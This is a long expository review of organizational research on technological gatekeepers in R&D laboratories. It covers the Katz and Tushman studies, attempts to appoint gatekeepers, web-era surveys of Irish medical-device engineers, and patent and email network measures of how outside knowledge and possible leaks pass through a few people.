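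A more serious difficulty is that 15 of the 20 gatekeepers were supervisors, and the other five were too few for Katz and Tushman to analyze separately. They were therefore largely comparing projects whose supervisor talked to many people with projects whose supervisor talked to fewer. A very communicative supervisor might help a development team by keeping its members coordinated, but get in the way of scientists who work best when left alone. This would produce opposite results for the two types of work even if no useful knowledge came in from outside.

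More detail about the conversations might have settled some of these questions. Survey respondents did mark whether each conversation concerned technical problem-solving or administration, but Katz and Tushman counted both kinds when they identified gatekeepers. A supervisor who spent the day giving instructions could therefore rank as high as one who spent it explaining a new technique from outside.

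Gatekeepers' contacts elsewhere in the company may also account for part of the result. In *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, Tushman and Scanlan (1981) found that people who span one boundary often span others. They also found that the characteristics of boundary spanners depend on their group's work and on which boundary they cross. This fits the view that different work calls for different kinds of contact, although the findings describe the boundary spanners and not the performance of their projects.

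If the overlap was similar in Katz and Tushman's laboratory, its gatekeepers probably also knew many people in the company's marketing and manufacturing divisions. Those contacts could have had opposite effects on research projects and development projects. Katz and Tushman found that development projects performed better the more they talked to these divisions, while research projects performed worse the more they discussed administrative matters with them. But development projects did best when all their members talked to the divisions, so one well-connected person is unlikely to account for the whole benefit.

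All of these results come from one company. Its development work may have been unusually local, in which case its engineers would have needed more translation than engineers elsewhere. Its managers also helped define the categories of research, development and technical service, which another company might define differently. The general finding that a gatekeeper's value depends on the type of work is therefore safer to apply elsewhere than the size of the effect for any one type.

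## Follow-up studies and attempts to appoint gatekeepers

Most of the gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory were also project supervisors, so their contacts might have come with the job. If so, a company can create a gatekeeper by giving somebody the right position, but if the role depends on the person, the company can only find its gatekeepers and try to keep them. A fifteen-week survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but several researchers followed the same laboratory for years, and others studied companies that tried to appoint gatekeepers.

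### Gatekeepers through reorganizations

Taylor followed the technical communication of 184 engineers in a high-technology R&D laboratory for five years. The surveys identified gatekeepers consistently, even though the laboratory changed its organizational structure, gave engineers new technical assignments and altered the membership of its groups. Taylor (1986), in *The impact of organizational change on the technological gatekeeper role*, also found that the same individuals kept appearing as gatekeepers over seven years in a military engineering laboratory. The two papers may describe the same laboratory, in which case the second extends the first and does not independently confirm it.

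If the role came from a particular assignment, the reorganizations should have produced new gatekeepers. Habit could explain why they did not, since people may keep talking to their old contacts for a while after a move. In *A longitudinal study of communication in research*, Taylor and Utterback (1975) give some idea of how long such habits last, based on a laboratory where three groups had new technical assignments or new administrative control. At first, engineers whose administration changed kept their earlier patterns of communication, and project teams still depended on the specialist groups where their members had worked. Eighteen months later, the groups with new administration had rebuilt their communication and become self-contained.

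Most engineers' contacts eventually followed the organization chart, but Taylor's gatekeepers kept their role for more than three times as long, so habit is an unlikely explanation. Rank is harder to rule out, because a supervisor who moves to another group is usually still a supervisor. The results are good evidence that the role does not depend on a particular assignment, but weaker evidence that it does not depend on rank.

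A company worried about leaks could not expect to stop them by moving a gatekeeper to another project, because the gatekeeper would probably keep the outside contacts and would now know about two projects. But Taylor studied reorganizations, so his results do not show how gatekeepers would respond to a rule against talking to outsiders.

### Gatekeepers' later careers

Katz and Tushman returned to their laboratory about five years after the survey to find out what had happened to its project supervisors. In the meantime, the company had introduced a technical ladder. The table compares the 15 supervisors who had been gatekeepers with the 43 who had not.

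| Position after about five years | Gatekeepers | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| In management above project level | 11 (73%) | 16 (37%) |
| On the technical ladder | 1 (7%) | 12 (28%) |
| No higher than before | 0 | 7 (16%) |
| No longer at the laboratory | 3 (20%) | 8 (19%) |

Gatekeepers were about twice as likely as other supervisors to rise into management. If both groups had the same prospects, a gap this large would occur only about 2 or 3 percent of the time. The one gatekeeper on the technical ladder had also gone into management first, and the company moved him to the technical ladder when he proved ineffective as a manager.

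Outside contacts probably had little to do with these promotions. The other supervisors who rose into management had talked to colleagues almost as much as the gatekeepers did, but had far less contact with outsiders. Supervisors who went up the technical ladder had averaged only 39.7 conversations a week inside the organization, a little over half as many as either group of future managers, and 1.4 outside. The company seems to have chosen managers from among the supervisors who talked most to their colleagues, a group that by definition includes gatekeepers.

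Within five years, all 15 gatekeeping supervisors had either been promoted or left. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's finding that the same people remained gatekeepers for at least that long, unless gatekeepers can keep the role after a promotion or Taylor's laboratory promoted them more slowly. Allen seldom found gatekeepers in higher management, which suggests that many lose the role as they rise. Katz and Tushman did not repeat their communication survey, so they could not tell whether the 11 new managers still talked to outsiders.

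Whether gatekeepers keep their old outside contacts after a promotion would matter to a company with secrets. Those who do become a more serious leak risk, because managers know about more projects than project supervisors do.

### The people who worked for gatekeepers

Gatekeepers also seem to have affected their subordinates' careers. Katz and Tushman's *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Boundary Spanning and Project Supervision* (1982) followed the laboratory's other professional staff over the same five years. The laboratory nearly doubled in size, yet 31 percent of the project members left. The table shows how many stayed, excluding retirees.

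| Age at the start | Stayed, if the supervisor was a gatekeeper | Stayed, if the supervisor was not |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 11 of 13 (85%) | 25 of 49 (51%) |
| 30 to 35 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Over 35 | 19 of 24 (79%) | 65 of 83 (78%) |

Engineers under 30 who worked for a gatekeeper were about as likely to stay as people over 35, while half of the under-30s who worked for other supervisors left. The difference appeared in research, development and technical service, although each comparison included no more than six people who worked for a gatekeeper.

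The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In a two-sided test on the under-30s, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5 or 6 percent of the time. Katz and Tushman also chose the age groups after seeing how retention varied with age, which tends to make a difference look more significant than it is.

They found a similar pattern in promotions. Most new managers came from the 27-to-32 age range. Among project members of that age, 7 of the 17 who worked for gatekeepers became managers, compared with 8 of the 46 who worked for other supervisors. Chance would produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time. Most of the difference came from development projects, where two-thirds of the gatekeepers' subordinates of this age became managers, compared with 18.5 percent of the others. This fits the earlier finding that gatekeepers are most useful in development, but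 the groups are very small.

Some obvious explanations do not fit the evidence. People whose supervisors rose into management were no more likely to rise themselves, so the frequent promotion of gatekeepers does not explain their subordinates' promotions. Nor did working on a highly rated project make people more likely to stay or to become managers. A supervisor's wide contacts within the company were not enough either. Katz and Tushman identified supervisors who were well connected to their own department and to other parts of the company but were not gatekeepers, and only 62 percent of the people who worked for them stayed.

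Supervisory rank seems to have mattered. In the five projects with a gatekeeper who was not the supervisor, 58 percent of members under 35 stayed, about the same as the 56 percent in projects with no gatekeeper. Where the supervisor was a gatekeeper, 84 percent stayed. So even if the role of passing on knowledge depends on the person, its apparent effect on young colleagues' careers may also depend on whether that person is the supervisor.

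Katz and Tushman suggest that frequent contact with superiors, which any supervisor could provide, keeps young engineers from leaving. Engineers under 30 who stayed had talked more to their department heads, and generally to their own supervisors, than those who left. Using these two kinds of contact, Katz and Tushman correctly classified 74 percent of the young engineers as staying or leaving, whereas guessing that everybody stayed would have been right for 58 percent. After accounting for this contact, they found that having a gatekeeper as supervisor made no significant difference to whether the engineers stayed.

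But contact with superiors can explain gatekeepers' better retention of subordinates only if those subordinates had more of it. Katz and Tushman report that, overall, young engineers working for gatekeepers had very similar communication patterns to the others. The gatekeepers' group had only 13 people, so the analysis may have been too small to detect a separate effect of having a gatekeeper as supervisor.

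Engineers were not randomly assigned to supervisors. As Katz and Tushman acknowledge, gatekeepers may have attracted people who were already likely to stay or do well, or managers may have sent such people to them. A well-known supervisor could presumably be selective about whom to take on.

If gatekeepers do persuade young engineers to stay, less knowledge leaves with people who change employers. A company that drove its gatekeepers away to keep knowledge from leaking in conversation might then lose more knowledge through resignations.

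### Formal gatekeeper programs

Some companies tried to create gatekeepers before there was evidence about whether they could. The British glassmaker Pilkington had a formal scheme by 1970. Its Technical Communications Centre ran the scheme, which was meant to give all staff a clear and easy way to obtain technical information. Yates (1970) describes the scheme's methods in *The Pilkington Technical Communications System* and suggests that Pilkington was the first organization to try to formalize Allen's idea.

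Yates defines a gatekeeper as someone whom colleagues usually consult first when they need information. This definition describes an internal communication star, since it does not require outside contacts. Starting with such people makes some sense, because colleagues already trust them and an information center can supply them with outside news. However, a star who gets that news from reports cannot question the people who wrote them, and may misunderstand the reports for the same reasons as everyone else. Yates's paper describes how the scheme worked but does not test whether knowledge spread better because of it.

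According to Katz and Tushman, a number of R&D facilities had similar programs by 1981. They thought management could help gatekeepers but could not "decree" an interest in outside technology, which people usually either have or lack. Management could more easily improve the gatekeeper's position inside the laboratory, for example by moving his or her desk closer to the other engineers on a project. Even then, contacts with colleagues would take time to develop.

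They also warned that a formal program could discourage the conversations it was meant to encourage. Engineers have to feel safe bringing their mistakes and half-formed questions to a gatekeeper, and may stop if the gatekeeper has an official position and might judge them. This worry is reasonable, but the prospect of being judged doesn't always keep people from talking. Most of the gatekeepers they studied were supervisors, who normally judge people's work, and their colleagues still talked to them a great deal.

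### Appointed boundary spanners

*Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?* (Nochur and Allen, 1992) is the most direct test of whether companies can create gatekeepers. A major company had formally appointed technical staff to bring new technologies from its corporate research center into its operating units. The appointees had more contact with the center and were more likely to adopt its technologies in their own work, but they were not effective at transferring those technologies to the rest of the technical staff.

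The appointees therefore completed only the first step of the two-step flow. They took in knowledge from outside their own unit and understood it well enough to use it, but they were boundary spanners rather than gatekeepers because they passed little of it on to their colleagues.

This is nearly the reverse of what Katz and Tushman's advice suggests, since they thought management could not create outside interests but could do more about contacts with colleagues. One reason for the difference may be that the research center belonged to the same company. Management can tell two of its own divisions to talk to each other, but it has no such authority over a university physicist. The company may also have chosen people who already had contacts at the center, in which case the appointments did not create even those contacts.

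There are several plausible reasons why the second step failed. Managers cannot easily see whom engineers consult, so they may have appointed people who were interested in new technology but whom few colleagues asked for advice, and a title would not have changed that, at least not quickly. The technologies may also have been unsuitable. An engineer who hears about a new technique from an appointee and decides against it has still learned something, although no technology has been transferred.

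*The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, by Levina and Vaast, reports from two long-term field studies that people an organization names as boundary spanners do not always become "boundary spanners-in-practice". To become one, a nominee has to take some part in the work of both groups, and both have to accept that participation as legitimate. The nominee may feel marginal in each group, and other research suggests that some people respond by siding with one of them. An appointee who used the research center's technologies but had little influence on colleagues would fit this description, although Levina and Vaast studied how organizations adopt information systems, not R&D.

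Allen held that gatekeepers "cannot be created by management", according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on his research. Nochur and Allen's result supports this claim but does not establish it in general, because it comes from one company's attempt to move technology between its own divisions. Allen was also one of the researchers. The company did not choose its appointees at random, and a different way of choosing them might have worked better. For example, it could have chosen people whom colleagues already consulted, as Pilkington's definition implies, and then given them more contact with the research center.

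Allen concluded from his work on international gatekeepers that sending staff from a company's home laboratory to a foreign subsidiary was unlikely to produce gatekeepers there. His work suggests that a company would do better to bring a subsidiary's engineers to the home laboratory for a time and then send them back to colleagues who already know them. Management would still have to find people with the right interests and abilities, but it would supply the contacts they lacked.

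In Nochur and Allen's study, anything the appointees revealed to the research center stayed within the company. If a company made similar appointments to deal with outsiders, and the appointees again failed to pass on what they learned, the company would gain little knowledge and might leak some of its own, because each appointee would have more opportunities to reveal his or her work.

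## Surveys of individual researchers since the internet

Allen's gatekeepers worked when most engineers had trouble getting technical news from outside their company. Search engines removed much of that trouble. Whelan and colleagues began their study of the Irish medical-device group by considering whether engineers might now look things up for themselves and no longer need a gatekeeper, and concluded that this idea was "rather simplistic".

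They had surveyed a smaller group a few months earlier, in late 2007. Whelan, Donnellan and Golden (2009), in *Analyzing R&D Knowledge Flows In The Flat World*, studied the 42-person R&D division of an Irish firm that designs catheter-based devices for other medical-device companies. Of the 42, 38 filled in an online questionnaire about their technical discussions with colleagues and their use of the web, personal contacts and academic journals as outside sources. The researchers then interviewed ten members of the group. Whelan, Collings and Donnellan (2009), in *An Examination of Talent Management Concepts in Knowledge Intensive Settings*, describe the same 42 people, so the three papers cover only two groups.

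### Easy access did not make everyone a searcher

The table shows how many people in the smaller group used each outside source at least once a day. The external stars, the people who used outside sources most, probably include the group's gatekeepers. The paper gives only percentages, so the counts here are inferred from them.

| Source used at least once a day | External stars (9 people) | Everyone else (29 people) |
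|---|---|---|
| The web | 8 (89%) | 3 (10%) |
| Personal contacts outside the firm | 6 (67%) | 1 (3%) |
| Academic journals | 2 (22%) | 0 |

The gap between the columns means little, because people qualified as external stars by using these sources often. The totals are more informative. Only 11 of the 38 searched the web for outside knowledge every day, although all had internet access.

One reason was lack of interest. An external star said that some colleagues could walk into "a room wallpapered with valuable information" about their field and not notice it. Another was that people need to know a subject well to recognize what is new in it. In the larger Irish group, a gatekeeper who specialized in drug-releasing stents made this point about that field. Both of the external stars whom Whelan and colleagues interviewed there had finished PhDs within the previous two years, one in chemistry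 and the other in materials science. These findings fit Cohen and Levinthal's view that absorptive capacity depends on prior knowledge.

Searching also took time and some skill. A project leader in the smaller group recalled a project on an unfamiliar induction technology. One team member came back after half a day with a lot of information, whereas the leader thought others would have printed the first page they found. The leader knew of two people who could search this well. Whelan and colleagues call such people "advanced search agents", but acknowledge that the case study offers only tentative evidence that they exist.

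On the other hand, some useful knowledge now came in without a gatekeeper. Engineers in the smaller group were trying to design a handle for a shaft that would fit a catheter, and a brainstorming session had failed. They typed a few keywords into an image search, saw a ballpoint pen with the design they needed, and used a similar shaft. Nobody had to translate the idea for them, because they already understood the problem and could see from the picture how the pen solved it.

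### Were finding and spreading now separate jobs?

Whelan and colleagues conclude from both groups that the gatekeeper's role is now usually split between two kinds of people. External stars find new knowledge, and internal communication stars work out who could use it and pass it on to them. Some people still do both, but the researchers consider them rare.

Whelan and colleagues' main evidence that this is a change is a comparison with Allen's early research. They say Allen found that almost 20 percent of the staff were gatekeepers, because nearly all internal stars were also external stars. The Irish figures were 6 and 5 percent.

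However, the American laboratory that Katz and Tushman surveyed in the 1970s had about the same proportion of gatekeepers as the Irish groups. The table compares them, using the estimate of 20 gatekeepers derived from Katz and Tushman's published figures.

| Group | People in the analysis | Gatekeepers | Gatekeepers among those with the most outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| American corporation, 1970s | 345 | 20 (6%) | 20 of 69 (29%) |
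| Smaller Irish group, 2007 | 38 | 2 (5%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Larger Irish group, 2008 | 70 | 4 (6%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

If these figures are right, most people with many outside contacts were not internal stars even before the web. The web may have changed how they found information, but it probably did not create the division between those who find it and those who spread it. Allen's laboratories may have been unusual, or the overlap between the two kinds of star may have been smaller than his comparisons of averages suggested.

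The comparison is not exact, because an engineer who spent hours on the web and spoke to nobody could count as an external star in Ireland but not in the American laboratory. Including such engineers would tend to make finding outside knowledge look more separate from spreading it. In the smaller group, the two gatekeepers slightly preferred to get outside knowledge by talking to people, so a ranking based only on personal contacts might have shown more overlap.

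The interviews are better evidence that finders and spreaders work together. In the larger group, an external star said that searching the web left her little time to spread what she found. When she came across something she couldn't use, she usually told a well-connected colleague, because he knew what everyone was working on and could ask whether anybody wanted it.

An internal star in the smaller group had done the same thing on the morning of his interview. An engineer had emailed him a video about solid modeling (building a three-dimensional computer model of a part). The subject was outside his area, so he forwarded the video to a colleague who did such modeling and asked, "have you seen this?" He contributed by knowing who would want the video and translated almost nothing, which suggests that Allen's emphasis on translation does not fit every case.

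These examples show that knowledge sometimes travels in two steps through two people, but 21 interviews cannot establish how often.

### What the web left for people to do

The engineers could use a search engine to learn about a new plastic, but not to find out which of their colleagues might need it. Even in a group of 42, some interviewees knew little about what people outside their own project could do. The best-connected person had been there from the start and had interviewed most of the staff for their jobs. He had read their CVs, so he knew who had experience with molding or cements.

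Email made it easy to send news to everyone, but people ignored much of it. Members of the smaller group complained about "email jockeys", who forwarded outside information to all their colleagues without explaining it. An internal star said nobody read their messages. In the larger group, many people decided whether to delete an email after seeing only its first two or three lines. The internal stars there sent news to colleagues they thought would be interested, with a sentence or two on why it was relevant.

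If the news looked useful, the recipient would talk to the internal star in person. Interviewees in both groups thought email was poor for detailed technical discussion. In the larger group, people often traveled to the company's American site for face-to-face meetings, and the company told job applicants to expect to travel.

Because of the web, colleagues also began consulting internal stars to check whether information was reliable. Medical-device companies have to document the information behind their products for regulators, so a mistake copied from a website can have serious consequences. A quality specialist in the smaller group said that project managers could find the rules on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, but still asked her whether they had understood them correctly and how the group had handled such matters before.

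Whelan and colleagues note that the earlier literature on gatekeepers does not discuss this kind of checking. The checking differs from the service Allen described because the project managers already have the outside knowledge when they come to the internal star. It resembles the coaching that Katz and Tushman proposed.

### Two explanations, and what they imply for AI assistants

Whelan and colleagues offer two explanations for the division of labor. In the study of the smaller group, they emphasize social skills. Technical news used to travel mostly by word of mouth, so a person had to be sociable both to get it and to pass it on. The web lets less sociable engineers get the news without passing it on. In the study of the larger group, they put more weight on information overload. So much information is available that searching has become a specialized job, which leaves less time for talking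 to colleagues.

The explanations imply different effects from AI assistants, which can find and explain technical developments on request. If the main problem is lack of time, a good assistant should shorten the search and free some finders to spend more time with colleagues, so gatekeepers might become more common. If the main problem is that many finders are not very sociable, an assistant would make it even easier to learn about the outside world without talking to anyone, and the two jobs would remain separate.

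The Irish surveys took place years before such assistants existed, so they cannot show which is right. They do suggest that an assistant could most easily take over much of the searching, and some of the translating if it could use the group's terms. To do what Dan did, it would also need information about what everyone was working on. A company could give it access to internal documents and messages, but secrets might then leak through the assistant too.

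An assistant may also add to the quality specialist's work more than it replaces her. The project managers went to her because they could not be sure they had understood what they found. They might trust an assistant's answer enough to skip that step, or the answer might give them more material to check with her.

### Gatekeepers and shepherds

Neither Irish study measured whether dividing the role improved the group's work. Whelan and colleagues leave this question to future research, along with whether helping everyone on the staff to search would be better.

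Some evidence about individuals comes from ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter (2017), in *Making a marriage of materials*. They used interviews and a large survey of R&D scientists and engineers to study three kinds of effort that people make to bring in outside knowledge:

- searching for it
- assimilating it, which means relating it to what colleagues know and putting it in terms they understand
- promoting its use inside the company

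They asked whether people do better to specialize in one kind of effort or to divide their time among several. They predicted that searching benefits people more when they also assimilate what they find, and that promoting an idea benefits people more when they have helped to assimilate it. The survey supported both predictions.

Ter Wal and colleagues use the term "gatekeepers" for people who combine search with assimilation, and "shepherds" for those who combine assimilation with promotion. In *sheep and shepherd*, an article for Imperial Business School, ter Wal explains that shepherds adapt an outside idea further, blend it with what the company already knows, and help it survive the company's project selection process.

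The two roles correspond to two stages of absorptive capacity. Gatekeepers build potential absorptive capacity, which means the company understands some outside knowledge and could use it. Shepherds build realized absorptive capacity by getting that knowledge used. The first stage does not guarantee the second, as Nochur and Allen found with appointed boundary spanners.

This definition of a gatekeeper differs from Allen's because it depends on how much effort people put into searching and assimilating, whereas the communication surveys ranked people by their contacts. An engineer who searched the web and explained the results carefully to two colleagues could be a gatekeeper under ter Wal and colleagues' definition, but would rank too low in contacts inside the laboratory to be one under Katz and Tushman's.

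Ter Wal and colleagues' results seem at first to conflict with the division of labor in the Irish groups. Ter Wal warns that a company will probably lose outside knowledge if its scouts merely introduce it and then move on. But the external star who told Dan about her discoveries and the engineer who sent the video both did roughly that.

The two findings can both be true, because ter Wal and colleagues studied the innovation performance of individuals. If a finder hands a good idea to an internal star who develops it into a product, the company gains as much as if one person had done both, but the finder may get no credit. Pure searchers could therefore perform poorly in a survey of individuals even if the company depends on them. The results are good evidence about what helps a researcher's own innovation record, but weaker evidence about how a laboratory should divide the work.

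Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a survey like this. Researchers with a good record may find it easier to get outside ideas heard, and so put more effort into promoting them. Their success would then be partly a cause of their shepherding as well as a result of it.

Ter Wal identifies several obstacles to both roles. Managers are often skeptical of outside ideas that do not directly benefit their department, and some see searching for them as a distraction. An engineer who hears about a new technology at a conference may decide it does not apply to his or her work and tell nobody. Some organizations deal with this by keeping people associated with a project from start to finish and rewarding them even if they contributed only the first idea. Such rewards would encourage finders to pass knowledge on, but would not by themselves give them the contacts to do it well.

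*The Factors Impacting the Evolved Role of R&D as a Gatekeeper*, a case study of one project, proposes that gatekeepers used only to share what they learned, but now also help to put it into practice. In ter Wal's terms, they have also become shepherds. This may not be very new, since most of the gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory were project supervisors, who presumably helped to put outside knowledge to use.

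### When specialized gatekeepers are worth having

Whether a company should rely on specialist gatekeepers depends partly on how it makes decisions. Cavallo, Colombo and Foss (2025), in *Internal organization and absorptive capacity in open innovation contexts*, model the specialization of gatekeepers and the delegation of decision-making authority as two choices for the firm. They assume that the value a firm gets from outside knowledge can depend on both, and derive propositions about which arrangement is best under different circumstances. They illustrate these propositions with four real cases, which show that the model can describe real companies. Testing it would require comparing the results of many firms that organized themselves differently.

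The earlier studies could not separate authority from specialization, so it is useful to look at them together. Gatekeepers who were also supervisors had both outside knowledge and some power to act on it. Nochur and Allen's appointees may have had only the knowledge. If so, their failure might have been partly due to their limited authority rather than their lack of influence with colleagues.

A firm could have plausible reasons for either choice. A specialist who can decide which outside ideas to pursue doesn't have to spend time persuading a manager who knows less about the subject. But specialists may overrate ideas from their own field, and a manager who sees the whole budget might choose better. Haas's review suggests that specialization itself is most useful when outside knowledge needs a lot of translating.

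Delegation also affects how much a gatekeeper could reveal. A gatekeeper who decides which outside developments to adopt has to know the company's plans, including what it has already tried and rejected, while one who only reports on those developments can work from a general idea of what the company needs.

### Reading, asking and telling

For a company worried about leaks, the most important change since Allen's time may be that people can now bring in a great deal of knowledge without talking to anyone. Of the 14 people in the larger Irish group who used outside sources most, 11 used the web daily but only 3 consulted an outside colleague daily. Reading a website reveals little or nothing about the reader's work, so a ranking of who brings in the most outside knowledge is a poorer guide to possible leaks than it would have been in the 1970s.

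Personal contact was more common among the top users in the smaller group, where 6 of 9 consulted an outside contact daily. With such small numbers, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups about 8 percent of the time. The smaller firm's business may also explain the difference, because its engineers designed devices for other companies and had good working relationships with suppliers.

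When the researchers asked members of the smaller group which outside sources mattered to their work, most named someone at a supplier, and far fewer named engineers at the local university. Such contacts give away more information than reading does. An engineer who asks a supplier whether a material can bend in a certain way reveals something about the design, and the supplier may have other customers who would want that information. Some members of the group also used online forums on product design, and a question on a public forum reveals the problem to more people.

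Gatekeepers may reveal more in this way than external stars do. The two gatekeepers in the smaller group had many outside contacts and phoned them regularly. Whelan and colleagues suggest that they could do this because they were unusually sociable. One of them said that the people in the tool workshop were a great source of ideas but helped only people they saw as peers, and would give a less helpful answer to a visitor in a three-piece suit.

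Being accepted as a peer probably involves giving information as well as getting it. Whelan and colleagues found that the group's internal stars enjoyed helping others but expected something in return. If outside contacts expect the same, a gatekeeper who told them nothing would soon learn less from them. This is an inference, because the surveys did not cover what people told outsiders.

Having different people find and spread information may limit what any one person can leak. The external stars had deep but narrow knowledge and relatively few regular contacts with colleagues, so they could have revealed a lot about their own specialty but less about other people's work. The internal stars knew something about almost everything, but those with few outside sources, like Chris in the larger group, had fewer occasions to reveal it. Only the gatekeepers combined broad knowledge of the group's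 work with frequent use of outside sources.

The protection is incomplete because information can travel both ways. When a finder brings news to an internal star, the two discuss which projects might use it, and the finder learns something about those projects. An external star with one talkative colleague may therefore know much more than a map of the group's communication suggests.

Efforts to bring in more outside knowledge may also weaken a company's protection of its own. Ter Wal notes that companies sometimes encourage openness while their legal departments discourage it to protect intellectual property. He also describes an employee who was invited to join a prestigious professional society, but whose manager did not think membership important enough to count in a performance appraisal. Ter Wal thinks this is a mistake for a company that wants outside ideas, and he may well be right.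 But if competitors' researchers belong to the same society, membership also gives the employee more chances to talk to them.

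## Email, patent and job-change records: how much passes through a few people

To measure how much of a laboratory's knowledge passes through its gatekeepers, researchers need to identify the gatekeepers and then compare their contacts with everyone else's. Email logs, patents and employment histories can help, since they do not depend on anyone's memory.

The simplest measure is each person's share of the laboratory's outside contacts, but it doesn't track what happens to the knowledge afterwards. A second measure, betweenness, is how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other people in the network. A colleague who is an engineer's only route to an outsider gets full credit for that connection, and two colleagues who offer equally short paths get half each. Using betweenness means assuming that knowledge takes the shortest path, although people may prefer to ask a friend who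 is further from the source.

Researchers can also delete a person from the network and calculate how much of the outside world the others can still reach. The result may differ from betweenness. When two colleagues offer equally short paths to the same outsider, both have some betweenness, but if either is deleted, others can still reach the outsider through the remaining colleague. The calculation holds the rest of the network fixed, whereas people in a laboratory would probably make new contacts to replace a colleague who left.

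Each kind of record is incomplete. A company's email server logs messages to outsiders as well as to colleagues, so researchers don't need the outsiders to answer a survey. But the headers give only the sender, the recipients and the time, so a message about lunch counts as much as one that explains a new method. The server also doesn't record phone calls, conversations at conference dinners or messages sent from private accounts, which people would presumably prefer for deliberately passing on a secret.

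Patents list their inventors, so researchers can connect people who have invented something together. These records cover thousands of companies over decades, but they leave out conversations, failed projects and anything a company chose to keep secret.

### Contacts and deliveries

An invented example shows how much the share of information passing through gatekeepers depends on what researchers count. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people. Five are gatekeepers with 20 outside contacts a week each, and the other 95 have 2 each. The gatekeepers have 100 of the 290 weekly contacts, or 34 percent.

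Now suppose every contact yields one piece of news, which gatekeepers pass to ten colleagues and everyone else passes to one. Gatekeepers then make 1,000 deliveries a week and the others make 190, so gatekeepers account for 84 percent of the total. If gatekeepers told only three colleagues each time, their share would be 61 percent.

Both figures are correct, but the first describes who hears information from outside, and the second describes how their colleagues learn it. Even the number of deliveries does not measure useful knowledge, since ten people may hear about a technique that only one of them can use.

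The share of contacts is the better starting point for estimating leaks, because a secret has to reach only one outsider. If every outside conversation were equally likely to give something away, gatekeepers would cause 34 percent of the leaks, though each gatekeeper would leak ten times as often as each non-gatekeeper.

### More contacts can mean less news

In the example, every contact is equally informative, but in practice a person with many contacts may have little time for each. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, studied this at an executive recruiting firm, using the content of emails as well as who wrote to whom. They focused on brokers, people who connect parts of a network that otherwise have little contact. A broker's contacts tend to know different things, so each message is more likely to contain something new. But brokers also communicate less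 with each contact, and Aral and Van Alstyne found that this can leave them with less new information in total.

In a week, a broker who gets two messages from each of ten groups learns 10 new things if half the messages contain something new. A colleague who gets 40 messages from a single group learns 12, even if only 30 percent of them contain anything new.

According to Aral and Van Alstyne, a broker's position is useful when contacts' information overlaps little and each contact's knowledge of a topic is fairly shallow and changes slowly. The broker can then learn most of what a contact knows from a few messages. The last two conditions probably don't hold in a fast-moving research field, so regular conversation with one or two well-informed friends might bring in more information than occasional exchanges with dozens of acquaintances.

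The same reasoning applies to leaks. An engineer who talks at length every week to one close friend at a competitor may reveal more than a gatekeeper who has short conversations with thirty people, even though a count of contacts would rank the gatekeeper as the greater risk.

Other email studies give these findings some support. *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks* confirmed the trade-off in a corporate email network studied as it changed. In an earlier paper on an executive recruiting firm, *Networks, Information & Social Capital*, Aral and Van Alstyne found that access to new information predicted people's productivity, so their measure of novelty seems to capture something useful.

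What counts as one piece of information is also debatable. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne, in *Productivity Effects of Information Diffusion in Networks*, distinguished "event news" from "discussion topics" in a recruiting firm, based on how people used them. In a laboratory, a competitor's success with a method would resemble event news, and anyone could pass it on in a sentence. Working out how the competitor did it would take much more discussion.

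The recruiters' emails are good evidence that the number of contacts can be a poor guide to the amount of new information. They are weaker evidence of how large the discrepancy is in R&D, because most of what recruiters tell each other probably needs less translation than a technical method does.

### Removing gatekeepers from cities

The best figures on what removing gatekeepers would do come from patent data on cities. Breschi and Lenzi studied 196 US metropolitan areas in a chapter of *Knowledge and Networks* (Glückler, Lazega and Hammer, 2017). They used patent applications that American organizations filed at the European Patent Office from 1990 to 2004, and treated two inventors as connected if they had shared a patent in the previous five years. They counted an inventor as a gatekeeper if the shortest path from another inventor in the city to an inventor elsewhere ran through that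 person.

Breschi and Lenzi measured a city's access to outside knowledge by giving each inventor in the city one point for every direct collaborator outside the city, half a point for every outside inventor two steps away, a third of a point for every one three steps away, and so on. They called the result external reach. If one inventor has worked with three outsiders, and two colleagues have worked only with her, she scores 3 and each colleague scores 1.5, for a total of 6. Half of this total comes from her own contacts and half from her colleagues' access to them through her.

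Access through gatekeepers made up 24 percent of the average city's external reach, and the gatekeepers' own contacts made up another 14 percent, so removing all the gatekeepers would have eliminated 38 percent. The other 62 percent belonged to inventors who could reach outsiders without going through anyone else in the city.

These averages weight small and large cities equally. Gatekeepers' share tended to be higher in cities with more patents, so it was probably above 38 percent in the typical inventor's city.

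The gatekeepers were also fairly numerous, averaging 91 per city, because an inventor could qualify by linking one colleague to one outsider. According to the chapter, removing the most important tenth of them would have reduced access through gatekeepers by 45 percent on average. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that this is about 11 percent of a city's total external reach.

Access through gatekeepers was also concentrated in a few companies. The four firms with the most patents accounted for an average of 78 percent of it, though small cities may have had few other firms with inventors who could act as gatekeepers.

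Breschi and Lenzi classified connections between inventors by city, so a gatekeeper for a city was not necessarily a gatekeeper for a laboratory. They counted a connection as external if the inventors were in different cities, even if they worked for the same company, and as internal if they were in the same city, even if they worked for competitors. An engineer who linked one company's sites in two cities could therefore be a gatekeeper, while one who linked rival laboratories across the street from each other might not be, even though a company worried about leaks would care far more about the second engineer.

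### Who holds the outside ties

*Technological gatekeepers, regional inventor networks and inventive performance* (Le Gallo and Plunket, 2016), a working draft, allows a more direct estimate of how outside ties are distributed. It uses European patents from genomics inventors in the United States and western Europe, and it too draws boundaries around regions instead of companies. Gatekeepers had above-average betweenness within the region and an above-average number of direct ties outside it. External stars also had many outside ties, but below-average betweenness within the region.

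The table shows each group's estimated share of all outside ties, calculated from the published averages and the group's size. It counts inventors once for each year they appear in the data.

| Group | Share of inventors | Average outside ties per inventor | Share of all outside ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | 14% | 7.45 | 35% |
| External stars | 28% | 6.04 | 55% |
| Everyone else | 58% | 0.5 | 10% |

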